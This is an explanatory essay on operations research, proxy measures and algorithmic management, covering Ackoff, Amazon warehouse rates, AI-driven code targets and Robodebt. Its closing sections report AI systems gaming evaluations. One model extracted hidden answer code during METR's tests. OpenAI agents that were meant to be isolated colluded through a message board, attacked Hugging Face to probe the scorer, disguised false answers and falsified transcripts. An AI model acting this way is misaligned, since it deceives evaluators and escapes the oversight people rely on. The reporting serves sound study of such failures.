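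Ackoff wrote that by the mid-1960s academics who had never practised operations research taught most of the American courses in it, and he accepted part of the blame. In a passage reproduced in *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003), he complained that analysts, who had once chosen methods to suit the situations they faced, now chose situations to suit their methods. The physicists and biologists of the wartime field teams had no common technique, but a graduate who had spent two years on one family of equations had good reason to look for problems that fitted it.

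Operations research had also moved from operations towards strategy. *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, a 1979 article in the American society's journal, described three decades in which analysts had kept solving short-term problems, tried to take on broader, longer-range planning, and put much effort into mathematics. Analysts got little feedback on long-range plans, as with RAND's bomber studies.

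New York's fire project shows how journals could favor theory over practical use. Peter Kolesar and Warren Walker devised a method to decide which idle fire companies to move temporarily into districts whose own crews were all out fighting fires. The city used it many times a day when alarms were at their peak. *Management Science* rejected their paper, and one referee objected that it contained "not a single lemma or theorem". The paper appeared in *Operations Research* instead and won the 1975 Lanchester Prize, the American society's award for the best publication in the field. Both journals did publish practical work, and Green and Kolesar count nine papers from the fire project in those two alone. But none of the project's academics had tenure yet, so a referee's preference for theorems could affect their careers.

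### Ackoff's argument

Ackoff gave two papers at the British Operational Research Society's 1978 conference, and the society's journal published them in 1979. In the first, *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, he declared American operations research "dead even though it has yet to be buried".

Ackoff started from the premise that an optimal solution is optimal only for the model that produced it. *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, his earlier textbook with Sasieni, had given the usual reply that if the model represents the problem well, its best solution will be close to the real one and considerably better than the procedure it replaces. But optimization can push a model, like a proxy, beyond the range where it is reliable. The University of Utah teaches this with a straight-line model. If a field yields 20x − x² sacks of grain from x bags of fertilizer, a farmer who has used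 between two and four bags has seen the yield rise from 36 sacks to 64, or 14 sacks per extra bag. A straight line through those two points predicts 218 sacks from 15 bags. The field would yield only 75, and its best yield is 100 sacks, from ten bags.

Ackoff's next premise was that solutions decay as conditions change. Some decay slowly, such as the order size that minimizes a shop's combined cost of deliveries and storage. In the standard model, if demand doubles and the shop keeps its old order size, it pays only 6 per cent more than it needs to. Others decay fast. In the emergency department with one doctor and twelve-minute consultations, a rise from 4 to 4.5 patients an hour lengthens the average wait from 48 minutes to 108. Ackoff's premise is sound, but how much it matters depends on the problem and on how easily the analyst can solve it again.

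Ackoff's best-remembered premise concerns what he called *messes*, systems of changing problems that affect one another. Solving each problem in a mess as well as possible does not give the best result for the whole. In a passage collected by the International Society for the Systems Sciences, he explains that the result depends more on how the solutions interact than on how each works alone.

Ackoff had described such a case in a 1967 article, "Management Misinformation Systems". A department store judged its buyers by how quickly they turned over their stock and its merchandisers, who set the prices, by profit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the merchandisers will probably sell 800 coats but ask for 1,000 in case demand is strong. The buyers know this and order 800. With only 800 coats, the merchandisers raise the price until 800 is the most they can hope to sell and 640 is the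 likely number. The buyers then order 640, and next time 512. Each department does well by its own measure while the store runs out of stock. According to Ackoff, the store avoided this only by forbidding the two departments to communicate.

RAND's economists had called this danger suboptimization and looked for better criteria. Ackoff thought analysts would keep failing as long as they extracted separate problems from the mess, a view close to Rittel and Webber's account of wicked problems. But in his own example, judging both departments by the store's profit seems to be a simpler remedy. Problems that hardly affect each other can also be solved separately with little loss, and a manager who insisted on treating everything together might never reach a decision.

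Ackoff also attacked the habit of predicting the future and then preparing for it. A brewer who forecasts falling sales and closes a plant may lose customers he could have kept. Ackoff denied that keeping their own values out of the work made analysts objective, since the choice of what to maximize already reflected somebody's values.

In the second paper he proposed that the people affected should plan for themselves, with analysts' help. They would describe the mess, design the organization they would build if they could replace the present one immediately, and then work out the means, the resources and a way to check progress. Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, trace this *interactive planning* partly to his work from 1968 in Mantua, a poor black district of Philadelphia, whose leaders' slogan was "plan or be planned for".

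### Soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland, a former manager at the chemical company ICI, developed a better-known alternative at Lancaster University from about 1970. He had found that engineers' methods worked when a client could state the objective but stalled when the people involved saw the situation in different ways. His *soft systems methodology* helps them compare their views before anyone builds a model to optimize.

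In an invented example, hospital patients who are well enough to leave spend days waiting in bed, and the managers want an analyst to schedule discharges. Using Checkland's method, the analyst would first interview people and draw a *rich picture*, a sketch of the people involved, what passes between them and where they conflict. It might show consultants who approve discharges in the morning, a pharmacy that sends up medicines in the late afternoon, a council that pays for care at home, families who learn the discharge date too late, and managers whose superiors judge them by the number of beds free at noon.

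The group then writes several *root definitions*, each a short statement of what the service would be from one point of view. Checkland's checklist for them has six elements, which students remember as CATWOE:

| Element | If the purpose is to free beds | If the purpose is to get people home |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, who benefit or suffer | Patients waiting for a bed | Patients leaving and their families |
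| Actors, who do the work | Ward staff and bed managers | Ward staff, pharmacists and home carers |
| Transformation | An occupied bed becomes a free one | A patient fit to leave becomes a person coping at home |
| Worldview | Beds are scarce and sicker people need them | Treatment has failed if the patient can't cope afterwards |
| Owners, who could stop it | The hospital | The hospital and the council |
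| Environment, taken as fixed | The number of beds | The council's budget and the patients' homes |

The group then draws a *conceptual model*, a diagram of the activities that one of these definitions would logically require. Under the second definition, staff would have to find out about the patient's home, estimate a leaving date, arrange care, prepare medicines, tell the family, move the patient and check a week later that he was coping. The group compares this diagram with what the hospital actually does, asking of each activity whether anyone does it, who, and how they would know if it went badly. They might find that nobody telephones patients after a week, and that nurses ask the council for care only once a consultant has declared the patient fit.

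Finally, they look for changes that make sense in the model and that the people concerned will accept. If care takes four days to arrange, asking for it soon after admission instead of on the last day could save each patient four days in bed. With ten such patients, that would save 40 bed-days a week, or nearly six beds. If the council refused to pay for weekend assessments, the group would drop that idea. A scheduling model built for the managers' original request could have put the discharges in a better order without anyone questioning when the nurses asked for care.

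Michael Pidd, a management scientist at Lancaster, applied root definitions to his own profession. In *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001), he wrote five for the Operational Research Society. In three of them (the exclusive sect, the service provider and the co-operative), the society's customers were its own members. In the "evangelists" definition, the customers were organizations that might use operational research. The society could therefore please its members and still fail by the "evangelists" definition.

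The systems theorist Michael Jackson objected in the 1980s that the method assumes a fairly open discussion. But a porter may not contradict a consultant, and a council can withhold money, so an agreement may only reflect who had the most power.

### Other methods, and whether they work

British researchers developed several more of these *problem-structuring methods*. In Colin Eden's approach, analysts map each person's beliefs about cause and effect, then merge the maps for the group to discuss. Planners using John Friend's strategic choice approach list linked decisions, mark the uncertainties, and settle what they must decide now. Jonathan Rosenhead's robustness analysis favours first steps that leave many good options open. Drama theory, which Nigel Howard and others derived from game theory, examines the threats and promises that keep parties from agreeing.

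The evidence for all of these methods is thin. In 2004 John Mingers and Rosenhead reviewed the published applications and found many that reported success, in companies, hospitals and government. Most were case reports by people who had run the projects themselves. They had little reason to publish failures, and they seldom compared their results with those of a similar organization that hadn't used the method. Surveys of practitioners have found satisfied users, but people who disliked a method would probably have stopped using it. The main benefit claimed for these methods, a shared understanding, is also hard to measure.

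Ackoff's longest collaboration, with the brewer Anheuser-Busch, has the same problem. The company's share of American beer sales rose from 7 to 41 per cent during the more than 30 years he advised it. A colleague quoted by Ramage and Shipp called Ackoff's contribution considerable but admitted that nobody could trace the precise causes. Some of his best-documented work there, experiments in the 1960s that varied advertising between sales areas, was close to the older style of operations research.

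A hospital group could test Checkland's method by using it in ten randomly chosen wards and an ordinary working party in ten others, then comparing delays and readmissions. Pidd reports that sceptics think soft methods merely codify what intelligent practitioners do anyway. He doubts it is that simple, but the sceptics are hard to answer without such trials.

### Airline seats and delivery lorries

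Defenders of optimization replied that its critics were giving up too much. Hansen (1989) argued that the classical approach, based on mathematical programming, was still valid. By then, the defenders' best example came from the airlines.

An airline with both full-fare and discount passengers has to decide how many seats to hold back, because holiday travellers book early and business travellers book late. Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a simple rule in 1972. Hold back one more seat as long as

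full fare × chance of selling that seat at full fare > discount fare

Suppose the fares are $300 and $120, and full-fare demand averages 40 passengers with a standard deviation of 15. The thirtieth seat held back has about a 75 per cent chance of selling at full fare, so it is worth about $224 and the airline should keep it. The fiftieth has about a 25 per cent chance and is worth about $76, so the airline should sell it at the discount. The expected value of holding back one more seat equals the discount fare at about 44 seats.

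American Airlines built a much larger system on this reasoning, and the system also allowed for passengers who didn't turn up and those changing planes. In 1992 its analysts estimated that this *yield management* had brought in $1.4 billion over three years, a period in which its parent company's net profit was $892 million. The airline's estimate depends on a calculation of what the same flights would have earned without the controls. Some of the money must have come from passengers who would otherwise have paid less, so Pidd's question about optimization, "improvement for whom?", applies here too.

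Optimization had similar success even sooner in delivery routing. In October 1981, Air Products, which supplies industrial gases, began using a program that chose which customers its lorries should visit each day and in what order. The mathematical problem had up to 800,000 variables. Dispatchers could change the schedule on screen before the lorries left. The company reported saving 6 to 10 per cent of operating costs. The parcel company UPS later put the savings from its own routing software at $300 million to $400 million a year.

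Ackoff's premises also held for these tasks, but they mattered less. Companies soon noticed errors in the model because seats were empty or lorries were late. They solved the problem again every day, so a solution had little time to become outdated. They also agreed internally on the goal, either more revenue or lower costs, and could treat their fleets and depots as fixed during the calculation. Ackoff had never extended his criticism to tactical work such as scheduling, but Pidd thinks he underestimated the value of mathematics in strategy, and cites the large pricing models as evidence.

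Even airline seat allocation could turn into a mess. If travellers who would have paid $300 find and buy discount seats, the airline records fewer full-fare sales. If its forecast of average full-fare demand then drops from 40 to 35, the rule holds back 39 seats instead of 44. That leaves more discount seats for these travellers to buy, which lowers the next forecast further. Researchers later named this the spiral-down effect. It closely resembles the department store's shrinking coat orders, except that a program is responding to its own earlier decisions. The remedy is a better model of how customers choose, so the effect supports Ackoff's diagnosis but not his conclusion that analysts needed to abandon optimization.

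Practitioners of optimization also adopted some of the criticism. In *Optimization Tradecraft*, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) insist on a summary without mathematics that first states the problem and why it matters. An INFORMS article (2018) recommends testing an optimized plan in a simulation with random events, because many models fail by ignoring chance or employees' imperfect decisions.

### Was there a crisis?

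Many people in the profession thought at the time that their field was in trouble. *OR/MS: Dead or Dying?*, an essay of the late 1970s, complained that university staff cared more about publishable results than practical problems. *The Last Mohicans of OR* described a deeply felt identity crisis. Rolfe Tomlinson, who had led operational research at Britain's National Coal Board, was milder. His *Some Dangerous Misconceptions Concerning Operational Research and Applied Systems Analysis* listed seven "near truths", including the idea that all rigorous thought can take mathematical form.

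Ackoff's criticisms seem to have fit the journals better than they fit practice, at least in Britain. A commission set up by the Operational Research Society reported in 1986 that practitioners made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, used statistics and other quantitative methods all the time, and thought that success depended on political skill. If these answers were typical, much of the mathematics that Ackoff objected to had never reached the people he feared it would mislead. Pidd adds that British master's courses already included projects inside organizations, which Ackoff had found missing in America.

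Privatization broke up the large research groups in coal, steel and energy, and many private companies closed theirs, although the commission had expected the balance between companies' own groups and outside consultants to stay the same. By 2000 the British society had about 3,000 members and its American counterpart about 10,000, and neither had grown much in twenty years. Pidd's graduates were still in great demand as business modellers, credit analysts and marketing analysts, but outside government few of their employers called the work operational research.

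## What happens where algorithms and AI now run work by measured output?

In the best-documented cases, the chosen measure rose, but the underlying objective improved much less, got worse, or wasn't measured. One software company doubled the number of code changes its developers made each month, but by the end about a third of the changes received no human review. An internal Amazon study linked the company's warehouse speed rules to injuries, and Amazon kept the rules. Australia's government claimed $1.8 billion from benefit recipients, based on a calculation that was unreliable for anyone with irregular earnings.

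### How common is algorithmic management?

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

| Share of firms using | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
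| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The first column overstates the software's power, because a firm counts as a user if a program draws up its shift rotas or records working hours, even if a manager still makes every decision and the program doesn't involve AI. The last column comes closer to showing where software runs work by measured output, because it covers software that sets targets, ranks workers, or rewards and punishes them. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. These answers are so uniform that some managers may have ticked most of the list without checking.

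According to the OECD, 60 per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. But nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Nearly 90 per cent said their firm had a safeguard such as guidelines or regular audits, though the survey could not test whether these worked. It also covered only managers, and the workers managed with the software may see it differently. The OECD is repeating its surveys of workers and employers in 2026.

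### Rates and idle time in warehouses

Amazon's warehouse workers scan the items they handle, so software can time each task and notice any long gap between scans. Taylor needed an observer with a stopwatch for this. The US Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the staff of the committee's majority under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes three measures:

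- *rate*, the number of times a worker must complete a task each hour
- *takt time*, the time allowed for each task
- *idle time*, or "time off task", when the worker isn't completing any task

The measures can reinforce each other. Suppose a worker has to pick 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If she spends six minutes walking to the toilet and back, those minutes count as idle time, and she has to pick an item every 10.8 seconds for the rest of the hour to keep up her rate.

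Amazon sets these requirements, although it has publicly denied that its workers have quotas. The committee's staff found that its warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the past seven years its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers at other companies' warehouses. The two comparisons differ so much because the industry average includes Amazon's own workers, who make up a large share of the industry. For example, if Amazon employs half the industry and 6 in every 100 of its workers are injured in a year, compared with 3.2 elsewhere, the average is 4.6. Amazon's rate is then 30 per cent above the average but 88 per cent above the rate at other companies.

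A higher injury rate doesn't prove that speed is the cause, since Amazon's work may differ in other ways. The best evidence on that point comes from inside the company. In 2020 Amazon began Project Soteria, a study of its temporary pandemic policies of giving workers more time off and not disciplining those who missed their speed requirements. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* recounts that the study found both policies lowered the risk of injury, and that the team asked Amazon to make them permanent. Senior managers refused because this might "negatively impact" productivity. They then told the team to look for ways to raise productivity without increasing injuries. A second study, Project Elderwand, calculated the most repetitions a picker could do without risking a back injury. It found that workers regularly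 exceeded that limit, but Amazon declined to impose it.

Amazon replied that the report's main premise was "fundamentally flawed". It argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its warehouses got faster, and over the past five years they had not. But a faster pace could cause injuries even while the injury rate falls, for example if it adds one injury per 100 workers and better equipment prevents two. Suspending discipline in the same warehouses is a more direct test, but a pandemic also changes staffing and the flow of orders, so Soteria's result isn't conclusive either.

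The injury rate is also a proxy, because injuries that need only first aid generally stay out of the official count. The committee's staff reported that Amazon's on-site clinics delayed sending workers to outside doctors, which could keep some serious injuries off the record. The staff's own evidence is weakened by its reliance on nearly 500 workers who volunteered their stories, since people who had been hurt had more reason to come forward. Amazon could have helped correct this, but in eighteen months it gave the committee only 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

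Later in December 2024, Amazon settled federal safety cases about ergonomic hazards at ten sites. It agreed to take company-wide measures and pay a $145,000 penalty. The settlement did not resolve whether Amazon's work rates were too high. The committee put Amazon's 2023 profit at $36.9 billion, so the penalty alone would give the company little reason to slow the pace of work.

### A target of twice as much code

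In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its developers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a developer's proposed set of changes to a program. Colleagues normally review the changes, which merge into the program once somebody accepts them.

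He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month:

| | Before the target | April 2026, or the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
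| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows a rise to 2.09 times the old figure. Developers mostly did not produce it by cutting their work into smaller pieces, although Campbell's law would lead one to expect that. Pull requests grew larger, new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The timing is also evidence against such splitting, because output hardly changed when the target was announced and rose when each developer began to use AI.

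It is harder to tell how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months to allow for other influences. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. But most of that comes from a correlation between developers' past AI use and their output, and productive developers would build up AI use faster even if it did not help them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the method. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. In programs begun before 2022, it was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

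The company had set no target for reviewing code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those months, the number that no human had reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

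Code review resembles the second task of Deming's airline clerk, which her employer could not count. Here review was crowded out even without a bonus, because AI had made code much easier to write but had done less to speed up careful human reading.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that merged slipped only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat. These are weak tests, though, because a lenient reviewer lets more changes merge, and developers undo a change only after someone notices the fault. The researchers can't rule out defects that appear later or code that becomes harder to maintain. They also don't know what the added code was worth to the company's customers. Meanwhile, spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

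The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new programs to work on, so its gains are probably larger than most firms can expect. Its loss of human review seems less unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by individual contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users accounted for it. The review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently because they run many coding agents at once.

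### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request still needs more work before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

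The gain shrank at each later stage. The number of projects rose by 50 per cent and the number of releases (finished versions that people can install or use) by 30 per cent. IT Brew reports a larger gap for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan likewise reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

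Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it released. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. The effect is easy to see in a standard production formula. Let c be the amount of coding and h the amount of human work, both equal to 1 before AI arrives, and suppose that they matter equally at that point. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

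output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising c to 2.8, a gain of 180 per cent, increases output by only 24 per cent, and unlimited coding would increase it by 26 per cent. If c rises to 2.8 and the human work also grows by a tenth, output rises by 36 per cent. On these figures, a manager who keeps pushing up the amount of code is working on the wrong part of the process, much as someone adding rinsing tubs to the field kitchen would have been.

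Releases and downloads are proxies too. A business that updates its software continuously may publish few numbered releases, and programs written for a firm's own staff never reach an app store. New apps also need time to find users, and total use can't rise much if people already spend all the time they want on their phones. The results therefore show that a firm would badly overstate its gain if it reported only how much code its developers had written, though they don't show that the extra code was worthless.

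### Robodebt

Australia's benefits agency makes fortnightly payments to people who are out of work or on low incomes, and each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, a scheme later known as Robodebt compared the earnings recorded by the agency with the tax office's yearly figures. When they didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the scheme divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

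Suppose, to simplify the rules, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no earnings for 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 in each. The tax office shows an income of $19,500. Averaging then gives:

- assumed earnings: $19,500 / 26 = $750 a fortnight
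- assumed entitlement: $500 − 0.5 × ($750 − $100) = $175
- assumed debt: 13 × ($500 − $175) = $4,225

She owes nothing. A man who earned $750 every fortnight, hid it, and drew the full benefit for half the year would have the same yearly income, $19,500, but would owe exactly $4,225. The calculation was right only for him, and the yearly figure could not distinguish the two cases. Payslips could, but the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, and few people keep payslips that long.

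The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income. The Department of Human Services had proposed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward in the 2015 budget. The government expected the package containing it to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

That figure gave officials a reason not to look closely. A false debt added as much to the expected savings as a real one, just as a dead farmer had counted the same as a dead guerrilla in a battalion's body count. Anyone who showed that averaging was unlawful would also have created a budget shortfall. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, and from 2017 a tribunal set aside debts based on it, but the scheme continued. In her preface, reproduced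 in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described the lengths to which public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

Templeman (2023), a government MP, told parliament that the scheme unlawfully claimed $1.8 billion from about 435,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly $4,100 each. APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and that the prime minister apologized. The government had to give back money it had counted as savings. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the commission's conclusion that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

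Robodebt was a fixed rule that applied the same division to everyone, and any critic could have checked it by hand. It did not learn from past cases or adjust itself to find more debts. The software mattered because it let the department send out far more claims than its staff could have examined, and so removed the officer who might have phoned an employer before asking for the money.

### The legal response

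The European Union has gone furthest in regulating software that manages people, but its rules mainly cover the about 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo generally treat them as self-employed and pay for completed jobs, so waiting time is unpaid. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), workers in several countries reported waiting for 30 to 50 per cent of their hours. A courier who makes €10 per hour of active delivery but waits for 40 per cent of his shift earns €6 an hour before paying for his bicycle or fuel. Some workers said bonuses and ratings pushed them to accept orders they considered unsafe.

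The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The first of its two main parts concerns employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise, and that what the app does in practice matters more than what the contract calls the worker.

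The second part covers the software. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and consult workers' representatives before making large changes. They may not dismiss anyone by algorithm alone, track off-duty workers, or try to predict who will join a union. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can also contest significant decisions and have a human review them. Such a right would have helped the woman in the Robodebt example only if the reviewer had time to look at her payslips and permission to cancel the debt. The silent approvals at the software company He and colleagues studied show how quickly human review can become a formality as volume grows.

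Most governments missed the deadline. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten more had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.

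More workers already have some protection than the count of four countries suggests. Spain and Belgium introduced their own presumption of employment in 2021 and 2023, as Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* points out, and Malta and Cyprus also have laws on the status of platform workers. Poland is late, but its draft law, described in Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), would go beyond the directive by letting labour inspectors reclassify workers and by covering intermediaries. But Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports unions' warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing laws. The European Commission can take late states to court, and the court can fine them. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

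The directive would usually not cover an ordinary warehouse, however closely its software tracks the staff, because the rules apply to businesses that organize work at a customer's request through a website or app. In the United States, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act was introduced in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. According to Senator Markey's office (2024), the bill would have banned quotas that lead to high injury rates and made companies tell workers which quotas applied to them.

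## What differs when a learning system replaces the human analyst?

A learning system is software fitted to data or a reward signal rather than written out as rules. A flawed measure can do more harm when a learning system uses it than when an analyst does, because the system searches further for high scores, acts on them sooner and depends less on people who might object. It can also use evidence that analysts had to leave out.

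| | Human analyst | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | Usually a handful, though Paxson compared 400,000 bomber forces | Often thousands or millions |
| Time between changes | Months or years | Days or hours, unless someone slows it down |
| Reasons | Assumptions and equations on paper, if the analyst wrote them down | A very large set of fitted numbers, sometimes with written reasoning |
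| Effect of decisions on later data | Often present, but a person revises the model | Often present, and retraining can pass it straight back into the model |
| People who carry out the decision | Officers, clerks or workers, who may refuse | Sometimes nobody |

### The best of a million

Suppose that each option has a true value V, but the system sees only a proxy, U = V + X, where X is an error. Let V and X be independent, and let both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Since the two vary equally, half of any high score is true value on average, and the other half is error:

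expected V, given U = U / 2

Choosing the highest score out of ten options gives an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. Choosing from a million options raises the expected score to 6.88 and the expected true value to 3.44. The wider search roughly triples the gap between the score and the true value, but it also roughly triples the true value, so it is worthwhile with errors like these.

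The result changes if very large errors are more common. On a bell curve, an error of ten standard deviations almost never happens. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if their probability falls much more slowly as they get larger. For example, let the error be X = Y − 2, where Y is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number y with probability 1/y². The average error is still zero, but one error in 10,000 is above 98. The heavy-tailed figures below are approximate.

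| Options searched | Score, bell-curve error | True value | Score, heavy-tailed error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.1 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 54 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 1,770 | 0.003 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the option that looks best out of a million is almost certainly the one with the biggest error, and its true value is hardly better than a random option's. An analyst who compared only ten options would have chosen a far better one.

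In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this for a system that accepts only options scoring above a threshold. If the errors have heavy enough tails compared with the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back to what it would be without selection. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

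Developers who train language models on human feedback use a second model, fitted to people's ratings, to supply the reward. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't solve the problem of errors in the reward. A model can behave exactly as before nearly all the time and, very rarely, give an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. Its average reward can then rise without limit while its measured departure from the original shrinks towards zero. Capping the reward would prevent this.

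The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring. But they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. In the emergency department, for example, very short consultations make the waiting times look best and are also the most likely to miss an illness. When error and harm occur together like this, a wider search can leave patients worse off than a random choice would.

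### Working on the score

Two investigations in 2026 found AI systems exploiting the way evaluators scored them. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

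METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure also depends on METR having caught all the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

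The other case involved *agents*, AI systems that work through a task with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

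The agents could soon produce a passing answer to any of their tasks. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They therefore spent much of their later activity making false answers look genuine, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers.

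Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information, so it would be too simple to describe each agent as maximizing its own score. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. Both cases come from tests of software or hacking skill, so they can't show how often AI systems behave this way in ordinary use.

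Soldiers in the 9th Infantry Division had also evaded checks on their results, but they had leave, medals and officers' careers at stake. The agents had no careers, so the usual advice to stop tying pay and promotion to a measure would not have helped. The pressure to score well probably came from the agents' training.

### Speed and reasons

According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found their universal cheat within four hours, whereas Coastal Command took about a year to put Williams's shallow depth setting into use. That delay let U-boats escape, but slow changes also give people time to notice a mistake. Suppose a company checks a policy against its real objective once a month. If an analyst revises the policy twice a year, the company can check each version about six times, but a system that revises it daily makes about 30 changes between checks. If results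 get worse, the company has to work out which of the 30 was responsible.

A decision is harder to criticize when nobody can read the reasons for it. Critics of Paxson's bomber study could at least read his assumptions. A company could publish every number in a learned model without anyone being able to see why the model ranked one job applicant above another. Human decisions can be opaque too, as the Comptroller General found when he asked for McNamara's cost analysis of the TFX.

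Recent language models partly make up for this by writing out their reasoning before they answer. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train the model on it, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because those models might only have learned to avoid detection.

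The records of what the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face were less trustworthy than the agents' written reasoning. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. But Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents wanted to alter their reasoning, which often described the falsification openly.

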